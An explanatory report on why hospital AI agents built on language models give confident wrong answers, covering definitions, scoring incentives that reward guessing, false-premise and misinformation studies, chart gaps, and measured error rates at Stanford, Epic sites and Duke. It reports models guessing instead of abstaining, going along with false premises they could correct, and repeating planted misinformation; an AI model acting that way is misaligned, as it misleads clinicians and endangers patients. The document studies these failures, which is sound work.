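# Hallucinated answers from hospital AI agents: causes, retrieval grounding, detection and governance

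## What hospital AI agents do and what counts as a hallucinated answer

Hospital AI agents are software systems, built on language models, that a health system gives its staff. Doctors, nurses and administrators ask them about a patient's history, medical evidence or hospital policy, and get answers in ordinary prose. Some answers contain statements that are false or that the sources do not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Researchers disagree about how much the word covers, so their error counts are hard to compare.

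### Models, records and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The hospital's standing instructions, the user's question, any documents the software supplies and the answer so far must all fit inside. The model also has general knowledge from its training, but its information about a particular patient is usually limited to what a person or program has put in the window.

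Context windows have grown enormously, but the more text a window contains, the less accurately a model recalls any one item from it. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this "context rot". Part of the cause is that the model relates every token to every other, which for n tokens means n² relationships, so doubling the text quadruples the number of relationships. The decline is gradual, and steeper in some models than in others.

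Hospitals most want to put the electronic health record, the digital file on a patient, in the model's context window. The US government's guide *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* lists diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, allergies, doctors' notes, radiology images and billing details among its contents, and a single record can combine material from many clinics, pharmacies and laboratories. Long illnesses produce long records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools that Stanford Medicine built for its staff, where one patient's timeline can run to 20 million tokens. Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which finds the relevant passages first and gives the model only those. Stanford's software counts the tokens and chooses a model based on the total. If the record is still too long for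 that model's window, the software splits it into pieces, processes them in parallel and combines the results.

"Agent" is the most loosely used of these terms. Engineers at Anthropic define an agent as a language model using tools in a loop. The model calls a piece of software, such as a record search, and uses the result to choose the next step. An earlier Anthropic guide, *Building effective agents*, contrasts this with a workflow, in which programmers set the steps in advance.

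Many systems that hospitals call agents do not meet that standard. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, found no shared definition of "agentic AI" in healthcare, and some interviewees rejected the label for most current systems. It also found no fully autonomous systems in clinical settings. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) instead sorts systems into three levels. At the lowest level, a system responds to explicit queries or fills in a report template, and a clinician confirms every decision. At the second, the system breaks a task into parts, calls specialised tools and presents a combined result for a clinician to review before anyone acts on it. No current system fully reaches the highest level.

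In everyday use, a hospital AI agent is any language model that a health system gives its staff and that can draw on records or documents. Some can also take several steps or use software tools. This loose definition is good enough for studying wrong answers, since a wrong laboratory value is equally wrong whether it came from one reply or a ten-step search. The stricter sense matters more once a system can act, because an early mistake can carry into later steps. This is becoming a practical concern. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that agents from Epic, the leading vendor of electronic health records, and agents that hospitals build with Epic's tools can now perform tasks in other companies' software.

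### Four kinds of tool

A model cannot report what never reached its window, so it helps to sort hospital tools by what each one has to work with.

The simplest hospital AI agent is a general chat tool inside the hospital's secure network. Stanford's SecureGPT, launched in January 2024, is a web page where staff can enter patient information into any of 18 models without sending it to a public chatbot. It isn't connected to the patient record, so staff paste in text from the chart. The model receives only what they paste, so if they leave out the allergy list, the model can't use it. Some hospitals connect such tools to other material. Arnett reports in the trade magazine *24×7* that Boston Children's Hospital linked its Internal GPT to the intranet and document libraries, so that staff can ask about a policy in plain language and trace the answer to the original document.

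When an assistant is connected to the patient's record, users don't have to paste text from it into the chat. ChatEHR, also from Stanford, opens as a tab inside the patient's chart. The user picks the types of data and a time range, and the software loads that part of the record before the chat begins. Penn Medicine has a comparable assistant, Chart Hero. Shah and colleagues report that only about a third of ChatEHR sessions draw on every available type of data, so the model often lacks part of the record. If it finds no sign of an earlier heart attack, one may still have occurred before the chosen time range. ChatEHR's standing instructions tell the model to mention that possibility when it cannot find something.

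Users usually have less to decide when the record vendor supplies the summary feature. Epic's clinical AI, Art, has a feature called Insights that summarizes the chart before a visit, and in early 2026 Epic reported that it was used more than 16 million times a month. The vendor decides what the summary is for and which parts of the chart it draws on, and those choices can be narrow. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, tested an earlier Epic summary tool at UC San Diego in 2024. It drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, so it could include a laboratory result only if a doctor had written it into one of them. Input and output together were limited to 8,192 tokens, and one physician complained that this had reduced a summary to two notes.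 The underlying model dated from March 2023, and by late 2025 models with context windows of 400,000 tokens were on sale. A larger window lets the tool read more notes, but it doesn't add types of document that the designers left out.

A fixed automation runs one prepared instruction over many patients' records, on a schedule or when an event triggers it, without a user typing questions. This makes it a workflow in Anthropic's terms. Stanford's screen for surgical site infections, for example, flags patients who may have developed an infection after an operation, and a trained reviewer checks them. Its designers accepted many false alarms so that it would miss very few infections, and their target is for reviewers to confirm about one flag in ten.

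A hospital can now move a tool from one of these groups to another by changing a setting. In September, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that administrators can link the company's healthcare chat product to Epic records, which turns a general chat tool into a connected assistant.

### One patient, three wrong answers

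In this invented example, a woman is in hospital with pneumonia. Her admission note lists a potassium level of 3.5, an allergy to penicillin and no previous operations. Three doctors each ask an AI agent about her.

One answer gives her potassium as 5.0, which contradicts the 3.5 in the note. The error could matter because 3.5 is at the bottom of the usual range and 5.0 is near the top, so it could mislead a doctor deciding whether to give her a supplement. Another answer says that surgeons removed her gallbladder some years ago. If the record doesn't mention surgery, nothing in it directly contradicts this answer, but the agent has still fabricated an event. The last answer summarizes her pneumonia accurately but omits her penicillin allergy, and the doctor reading it may be about to choose an antibiotic.

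The wrong potassium and the invented operation are both unsupported claims, meaning that the source record either contradicts them or does not contain them. Studies disagree about which to call a hallucination. Shah and colleagues use the word only for fabrications and call contradictions "inaccuracies", such as a laboratory value given as 5.0 instead of 3.5. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* defines hallucinations as outputs that the source materials do not support, which includes both. The San Diego reviewers used a single category for hallucinated or erroneous information. It included a summary that confused "moderate" with "severe" in describing a patient's narrowed heart valve, which Stanford's scheme would class as an inaccuracy. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education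 and healthcare*, reviewed 21 sources and concluded that the lack of an agreed definition makes it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are. The broad definition is more useful to clinicians because both kinds of error mislead them. Under that definition, a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that the sources do not support.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025), reviewers compared summaries with the original notes. One summary called a patient a former smoker when the patient was a former drinker who had never smoked. Others included follow-up appointments with rheumatology and neurology that the notes never mentioned. In 15 instances, the summary filled in a redacted gap in the original note, for example with "headache". Overstating certainty can also be an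 error. The instructions for Stanford's automatic checker count it as an inaccuracy when a summary changes a "probable" diagnosis in the chart to a "definite" one.

Omissions are harder to define, because whether a missing fact counts as an error depends on what the reader needed. An answer to "what was her last potassium?" can leave out the patient's penicillin allergy, but a summary for the doctor prescribing her antibiotics must include it. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions in their test arose this way, since the tool used one standard instruction for emergency and primary care physicians, who look for different things in a chart. Sometimes the relevant note never reached the model's context window. In other cases it did, but the tool still left the fact out. One San Diego physician pointed to a patient whose kidney transplant assessment appeared in a note that the tool had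 summarised, but not in the summary.

### Faithfulness and truth

All of these definitions test whether an answer is faithful to its source, not whether it is true.

An answer can be true but unfaithful to the record. Suppose the pneumonia patient's medication list includes insulin and no note mentions diabetes. An answer that calls her diabetic is very probably right, but Stanford's checker would still mark it as unsupported, because its instructions reject any fact that a reader could infer only with outside knowledge. This strictness is deliberate, and ChatEHR's instructions likewise forbid the model to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. As a result, some claims counted as unsupported will be sensible inferences.

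The reverse case, in which an answer matches the record but the record is wrong, is more dangerous. If a nurse entered a potassium of 3.5 when the true value was 2.5, an answer of 3.5 repeats the record accurately but misinforms the doctor. Bad medical advice in a chart creates the same problem. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a 2026 experiment in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models treated this as ordinary guidance, and an answer repeating it would pass a check against the discharge summary.

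Comparing an answer with the chart can show whether it is faithful, but checking whether it is true requires something outside the chart, such as a clinical guideline, a repeat blood test or the patient. Questions about medicine in general may not involve a chart. For example, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, asked several chatbots whether staff could place the return electrode for an electrosurgical device over a patient's shoulder blade. Arnett reports that several approved the placement, which can increase the risk of burns.

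### Why nothing in the wording gives the error away

A person who is unsure of a fact tends to hesitate, hedge or look it up, and readers rely on those signals without thinking about it. A language model produces supported and unsupported sentences the same way, by predicting plausible text, so an unsupported "potassium 5.0" reads just like a supported "potassium 3.5". Heydari and Alavi conclude from this that fluency and coherence are not evidence of clinical accuracy. The prose may even mislead the reader. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, William Small, who led a study of AI summaries at that New York health system, warns that AI can persuade clinicians that its output is correct.

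An omission is harder to detect than a contradiction or a fabrication because it leaves no statement for a doubtful reader to look up. Felix Busch, a radiology researcher at the Technical University of Munich, gave Arnett the example of a scan report summary that leaves out a lung nodule. The remaining text is grammatical and coherent, so a reader would have to know the original to notice the gap.

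Errors also become harder to recognise once they enter the record. If the doctor who received the answer about the gallbladder operation pastes it into a progress note and signs it, a surgeon who opens the chart a month later has no particular reason to doubt a colleague's signed note. A new software-generated summary that mentions the operation will be faithful to the chart, and an automatic comparison with the chart will find support for it. Generated text can become a signed note in very few steps. Epic, for example, sells a feature called AI Charting that listens to the visit and drafts the clinician's note.

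The Mount Sinai experiment is relevant to the last stage of this path because it shows that models will pass on a false statement that appears in a realistic note. Because the researchers planted the false statements, the experiment cannot be used to estimate how often an AI agent's own mistakes get past the signing clinician and into the chart.

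## Why a hospital agent gives a confident wrong answer

A hospital agent's answer depends on how developers trained the model, how the user put the question, what the record contains and, if the agent works in several steps, what it did earlier in the task. An error can start at any of these points, and the answer rarely shows which. The pneumonia patient's invented gallbladder operation could have come from a guess, from a doctor who asked when she had the operation, or from a note filed under the wrong patient.

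### Training

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the text in a very large collection. Post-training refines it with chosen examples and scores, partly to stop it from making false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that both stages contribute to confident errors. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and *Nature* published a revised version of the argument in 2026.

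They begin with a task simpler than writing: sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half the pile is valid and half consists of errors drawn at random. A language model can act as the sorter. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement more than a threshold probability (one divided by the number of possible errors) and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

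Here V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. For a birthday, V/E is only 1/364, since one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model gives to the statements it accepts as valid and how often those statements occur in the training text. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could fit its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. So a model that is bad at separating valid statements from false ones in some area will also write falsehoods there, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

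Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can easily tell correct spellings from errors and rarely misspells, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen exactly once so far. When asked for Kalai's birthday three times, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates, although the question asked for a date only if the model knew it.

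A patient's chart is a more extreme case. The pneumonia patient's potassium presumably appears nowhere in the training text, but many other potassium values do, so the model can easily produce a plausible one. The right number has to come from the context window, and if it isn't there, the only correct reply is that the value is unavailable.

Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* similarly stresses that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can always abstain.

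Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark each answer simply right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The revised article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on one factual test. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy score was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

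The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p−t)/(1−t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

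| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 points | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right beats admitting uncertainty. A hospital would want different confidence thresholds for different questions. A threshold of 0.75 may do for finding the right policy document, but an agent that is 75% sure a patient has no penicillin allergy should not tell the prescriber that the patient has none. Raising the threshold to 0.99 raises the penalty for a wrong answer to 99 points.

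The 2026 article also tests how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard looks worthwhile. Four models from late 2025 each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, compared the two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 too, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

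The researchers then wrote the scoring rule into each question. The models declined more often as the stated penalty for an error rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. This fits the incentive argument only in part. If the models guessed only because guessing usually raises their score, they should have stopped when it no longer did, so their confidence must also be too high. Kalai and colleagues also did not retrain a model under different scoring, which would have tested more directly whether scoring causes the guessing.

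Newer models have improved unevenly. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, scores models on hard factual questions, penalizing wrong answers but not declining to answer. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above zero. In a later table from the firm, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score of 43. This implies that it answered about 24% incorrectly and declined only about 9%, so when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one.

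On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports the highest accuracy, 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed at 8% by a tiny model that cannot have memorised much and presumably declines most questions. Models now differ greatly in how readily they guess, and a hospital that picks one on accuracy alone may get one that guesses more. The test uses general-knowledge questions without a chart attached, so the percentages do not carry over to questions about patients.

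### The question

Users sometimes ask questions that contain a false statement, usually by accident. A doctor who has mixed up two patients might ask why the team stopped insulin for a woman who has never taken it. A good answer would correct the doctor, but a model may invent a reason instead.

In a study published in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested how readily six models do this, using 300 fictional patient cases. Each case contained one fabricated term, such as a disease, symptom or test that does not exist, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. The models did so in 66% of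 cases on average, and the worst model did so in more than 80%.

A one-line caution that the input might contain inaccuracies lowered the average to 44%, and GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, made no real difference. This suggests that a confident explanation of the fake disease was the most likely text to follow a case that mentioned it. If the models had produced these explanations by chance, less randomness should have helped.

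Doctors don't normally ask about diseases invented to mislead a model. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review of such tests, classes the study as not mimicking real-world use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. The 66% therefore doesn't estimate how often hospital agents give wrong answers. It does show what can happen when a prompt contains a false detail, which a typing error or a misheard symptom could introduce.

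Sometimes a model goes along with a false premise that it could have corrected. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models illogical requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to each other. The models knew enough to spot the problem but complied up to 100% of the time, which the researchers attributed to training that rewards helpfulness. When they changed the instructions to allow refusal and to stress recalling the facts first, and fine-tuned models on examples of illogical requests, the models rejected nearly all such requests. This cause therefore looks easier to fix than a gap in knowledge.

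Invented terms are also convenient for testing, because any detailed answer about something that does not exist must be unsupported. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) uses them in 45 of 100 questions about orthodontics. It also grades the errors by severity, since a clinician would use a made-up citation differently from a made-up treatment protocol.

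Omar's group next tested models on bad advice instead of invented terms, in the February 2026 study that produced the "cold milk" discharge summary. Mount Sinai said the study used more than a million prompts and nine models, but two accounts of the published article, Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, give 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. Besides the doctored discharge summaries, the researchers used simulated cases checked by physicians and 140 health myths that physicians had picked from public forums.

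Overall, the models accepted nearly a third of the false statements. Dennstädt reports that they accepted 46.1% of those in discharge summaries and only 8.9% of those from Reddit. They accepted these statements even though, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the basic prompt asked them to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. An agent asked only to summarize a chart has no such instruction.

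The researchers' explanation is that models accept claims more readily when the text sounds clinical. The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't establish this by itself, because the two sets contained different claims. The forum myths included rectal garlic, whereas the discharge summaries contained false advice that a person might also miss, such as avoiding citrus before laboratory tests. Better evidence comes from another part of the experiment, which kept the claims the same and changed the wording around them. Adding that a senior clinician had confirmed the statement raised acceptance, while adding that many people supported it lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points.

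Larger models accepted fewer false statements. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Extra medical training did not reliably help, and one medical model scored 0% only because it refused to answer almost anything.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading models are now far stronger, so the percentages in both of Omar's studies probably overstate the problem in those models. The percentages may be more accurate for software that runs on older models, as the San Diego summary tool did.

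### The record

Real charts contain false statements that no researcher planted, and they also have gaps. Suppose surgeons did remove the pneumonia patient's gallbladder, but at a hospital whose records never reached this one. An agent could read every page of her chart and find no operation. It could correctly write "the record mentions no operations", but a model tidying up that sentence can turn it into "she has had no operations", which is false. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases outside their theory, which covers only errors that someone could judge from the prompt and the response. A stronger model can word the answer more carefully, but it cannot supply an operation that is recorded only in another hospital's files.

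Copied notes can also lead to wrong answers. Doctors often start today's note by copying yesterday's and changing what is new. Suppose a doctor writes on Monday that a patient needs oxygen, and Tuesday's note records that the team has stopped it. If the notes for Wednesday and Thursday still carry Monday's sentence, it appears in three notes and the correction in only one. The text doesn't show whether three doctors checked that she needed oxygen or one checked and two pasted the sentence. A model that goes with the majority, or with the most recent note, will wrongly answer that she still needs oxygen and cite a real note as its source.

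An agent can also present an old result as current because one result can have several dates attached to it. A nurse draws a blood sample, the laboratory reports the result later, and a doctor may quote the number in a note signed the next day. If last year's results arrive from an outside clinic this morning and the software files them under today's date, an agent that sorts by filing date will present a year-old potassium result as the latest. This mistake is harder to spot than an invented value because the number and its source are real.

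Abbreviations are another cause. Clinical notes are full of them, and some are used in only one department. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The replies gave three different wrong expansions, one of them a closed-end investment fund, and none included a request for more context. An agent that expands a local abbreviation in the same way can add a diagnosis no doctor made to a summary.

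Long records make all of this worse, because a model's recall declines as its context window fills. Splitting the record into pieces, as Stanford's software does when a chart is too long, relieves that problem but can separate notes that need to be read together. One piece may contain a doctor's note starting a blood thinner, and another a colleague's note stopping it. A summary of the first piece will correctly list the drug. Unless the summaries keep their dates, the step that combines them cannot determine which note came later.

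A model can make mistakes even when the text it is given is short and accurate. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7, although the word was in the question. Models receive text as tokens, not letters, so they don't have direct access to the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and got it right. Better models can therefore reduce mistakes in reading or counting what is in the text they are given, but they help much less when a chart is itself incomplete or out of date.

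### Several steps

An agent that works in steps has more chances to go wrong. To advise on a potassium supplement, it might have to open the right chart, find the latest result, check the units, look up kidney function, read the medication list and consult the hospital's dosing policy. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one run in five contains at least one error. To keep 95% of ten-step runs free of error, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

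The assumption that errors are independent is probably wrong, because errors tend to cluster in difficult charts. For example, if the agent makes no errors on nine charts in ten but gets each step right only 80% of the time on the tenth, its average accuracy per step is still 98%. About 91% of ten-step runs would then be free of errors, compared with 82% if errors were independent. On the difficult charts, however, only about 11% of runs would be. Those charts are likely to belong to patients with long illnesses and many doctors, for whom staff most want the help.

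This calculation also assumes that every error makes the final answer wrong. But an agent may notice an error and correct it, and some errors don't affect the answer. If the agent corrected half of its errors, its 98% per-step accuracy would in effect rise to 99%, and about 90% of ten-step runs would finish with no uncorrected errors.

Better models make each step much more reliable. If each step were 99.9% reliable, an agent could take about 200 steps before the share of runs without an error fell to 82%. But hospitals and vendors are likely to use some of that gain to give agents longer tasks, so the error rate per task may not fall as fast as the error rate per step.

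An agent may also guess in the middle of a task, when a search returns nothing. Suppose it requests this morning's potassium and gets a blank. The laboratory may not have run the test, the connection may have failed, or the agent may have searched under the wrong name. If the software returns the same blank in each case, the model cannot tell which of these happened, and it should report that it found no result. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to yield a confident answer. If the model does guess, it will probably choose an ordinary value such as 4.0, which nobody would question.

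The model can also report missing data as a negative finding. If a search of the allergy list fails, it may write "no known allergies", a stock phrase in clinical notes that normally means somebody asked. The agent then compares the proposed antibiotic with an empty list, finds no conflict, and drafts the order. The comparison and the draft order are each correct given what came before them, so a reviewer who checked only one of them would find nothing wrong.

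## How often deployed hospital systems make things up

These three figures each measure something different. Stanford's record assistant averaged 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. In a seven-hospital system, an automatic checker flagged 11.79% of the claims in summaries from an Epic tool. In an experiment outside a hospital, doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in notes of mock consultations.

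### Summaries at Stanford

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, on September 9, 2025. By December 1 the tool had written 23,633 responses. Shah and colleagues sampled a tenth of the conversations, which contained 719 summaries. A language model acting as judge compared each summary with passages from the patient's record and found an average of 0.73 fabrications and 1.60 contradictions per summary, or 2.33 in total.

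About half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged more than 3.5.

Clinicians requested these summaries during their work, so the figure is more relevant to practice than one from a laboratory test. But summaries made up only 30% of the sampled responses. Staff also used ChatEHR to look things up, such as whether a patient had had recent chemotherapy, and the 2.33 figure does not measure how often those answers were wrong.

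The team had run the same check before the launch, on 447 summaries from July 2025, when about 150 people were using the tool. Those summaries averaged 2.49 unsupported claims, and 44% had one or none. Nearly all of the later drop came from contradictions, which fell from 1.75 to 1.60 per summary, while fabrications went from 0.74 to 0.73. The drop is small, and the new users may have asked for different kinds of summary, so it is weak evidence that the tool got better. The rate did not rise when many more people began using the tool, which is more reassuring.

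Shah and colleagues also reviewed errors from the pilot by hand. Most fell into four types:

- putting events in the wrong order
- confusing numbers, such as laboratory values or vital signs
- naming the wrong person as having done something
- misreading the overall plan of care, for example by describing tests of a patient's lungs as tests of the heart

Most of these errors misstate something real in the chart, which fits the finding that contradictions outnumbered fabrications by about two to one. A ChatEHR user was more likely to see a real operation with the wrong date than an invented gallbladder operation.

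*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a similar problem with numbers in a tool that drafts handover notes for nurses in several Taiwanese hospitals. During development, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that did not appear in the record. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still judged the risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs, and the software now displays the recorded values directly. They kept the model for summarizing radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

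### Epic's inpatient summaries

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated IP Insights, Epic's inpatient summary tool, in a seven-hospital health system. They posted a preprint on medRxiv at the end of August 2026, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes the results. McGunigal (2025), in the Epic presentation *Healthcare Intelligence*, lists IP Insights among the company's live features and reports that 374 customers use some form of generative AI.

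IP Insights wrote 706 summaries covering 445 patient encounters. To check them, the researchers built a detector that splits each summary into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be judged true or false on their own. They developed it on 30 summaries, tested it against physicians' judgments on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. Those contained 40,452 claims, or about 60 per summary. The detector flagged 11.79% of the claims, about seven per summary.

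The figure is better read as a rate of unsupported claims. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims fabricated, but a detector of this kind would probably also flag claims that contradict the record.

The reliability of this rate depends on the detector's accuracy. In the five test summaries, physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of 295 claims and disagreed on nine. If the detector erred equally often in the other summaries, the true rate would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were missed errors. That gives a plausible range of roughly five to nine unsupported claims per summary. This range is uncertain because it rests on only five summaries, and claims about the same patient tend to be similarly easy or hard to check.

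The researchers also found that the tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes, or about 12 notes for a patient with 200. Charts contain so much copied text that a good summary may need only a few notes, so the percentage alone doesn't establish that the tool was cherry-picking, as Yesil Science describes it. But if an allergy appeared only in the other 188 notes, the 11.79% figure would not include its omission, because it covers only what the summaries stated.

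When the researchers had the tool regenerate a summary, it often produced a different one. Of 385 such pairs, 37.9% had the same meaning, including the 32.7% with identical text. The content differed in the other 239 or so pairs. Both versions could still be faithful to the chart, because there are many facts to choose from in a long stay, and new notes may justify a new summary. But two doctors who open the same chart on the same afternoon might read different accounts of the patient without knowing it.

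In a survey of clinicians in the study, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. Yesil Science takes these answers as a sign of deep scepticism. However, 45.9% were comfortable relying on the output with little verification, which suggests considerable confidence in summaries that average seven flagged claims.

### Notes from mock consultations

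The 1.47% figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They were developing software that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. They ran 18 experiments on transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, changing the instructions or the sequence of steps each time, and produced 450 notes.

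Two doctors from a group of fifty checked each note sentence by sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained a hallucination. The reviewers classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Fabrications were the most common type of hallucination, at 43%, followed by negations at 30%.

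The doctors also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcripts that the notes had left out. They found 1,712 omissions among 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. This can't be compared with the 1.47%, which is a share of what the software wrote. Because the transcript total includes sentences with no clinical content, the software omitted more than 3.45% of the relevant material.

An average note had 3.8 omissions and 0.42 hallucinations. Only about a sixth of the omissions were major, but those 286 were still more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A hospital that tracked only invented statements in notes like these would miss most of the serious errors.

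The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad versions of the software. In one experiment, the researchers had the model extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. The 25 notes from that version contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total from all 18 experiments. An earlier version without the extra step had produced nine. Another version, with more detailed instructions that included marking missing information as "unknown", had only one major hallucination and 10 major omissions, down from 24 omissions in the earlier version. The transcripts were the same throughout. A published rate therefore describes one configuration of a tool, and changing the instructions can make the rate several times better or worse.

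### Comparing the figures

| Measurement | Who checked | Reported result | Average per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, 719 summaries | Model judge | 2.33 unsupported claims per summary | 2.33 |
| IP Insights, 671 summaries | Automatic detector | 11.79% of 40,452 claims flagged | About 7.1 |
| Mock consultations, 450 notes | Doctors | 1.47% of 12,999 sentences hallucinated | About 0.42 |

The last column puts the results in one unit, but it is too early to conclude from it that IP Insights makes three times as many errors as ChatEHR, mainly because Shah and colleagues do not report how many claims a ChatEHR summary contained. If the average was about 20, then 2.33 errors would be nearly 12% of the claims, the same rate as for IP Insights. If it was 60, the rate would be about 4%. Both averages are plausible, since summaries written in response to a doctor's typed request could easily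 be shorter than Epic's standard ones.

The checkers also counted differently. Bodanki's detector judged each claim separately. Stanford's judge checked whether the record supported everything in a stretch of about 500 characters and explained any problem in a sentence or two. Stanford then counted errors from those explanations. If one stretch contained three wrong laboratory values, a short explanation might have mentioned them together, making the count too low.

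False alarms, by contrast, inflate the count. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues checked Scout, a record assistant at Duke's health system, using a method close to Stanford's but a different judge model. In 70 outputs written for set tasks in a trial, the judge flagged 51 claims as unsupported, or about 0.7 per output, and 67% of the outputs had none. The researchers then checked all 187 claims in five of the outputs by hand. The judge had flagged 17 of these claims, but the chart supported 11 of them, and two more were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four were real errors, about 2% of the claims, compared with the 9% that the judge had flagged.

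The Duke judge still agreed with the human reviewers on 176 of 187 claims, or 94%, because most claims were supported and it was right about all those it passed. A detector can therefore agree with physicians almost all the time even though most of its warnings are wrong, so the 96.95% agreement for IP Insights is less reassuring than it sounds. If Stanford's judge raised false alarms as often as Duke's did, the 2.33 would fall to about 0.8. Shah and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate, and Duke's may not carry over because the five outputs were not typical: they contained a third of all the flags in the 70.

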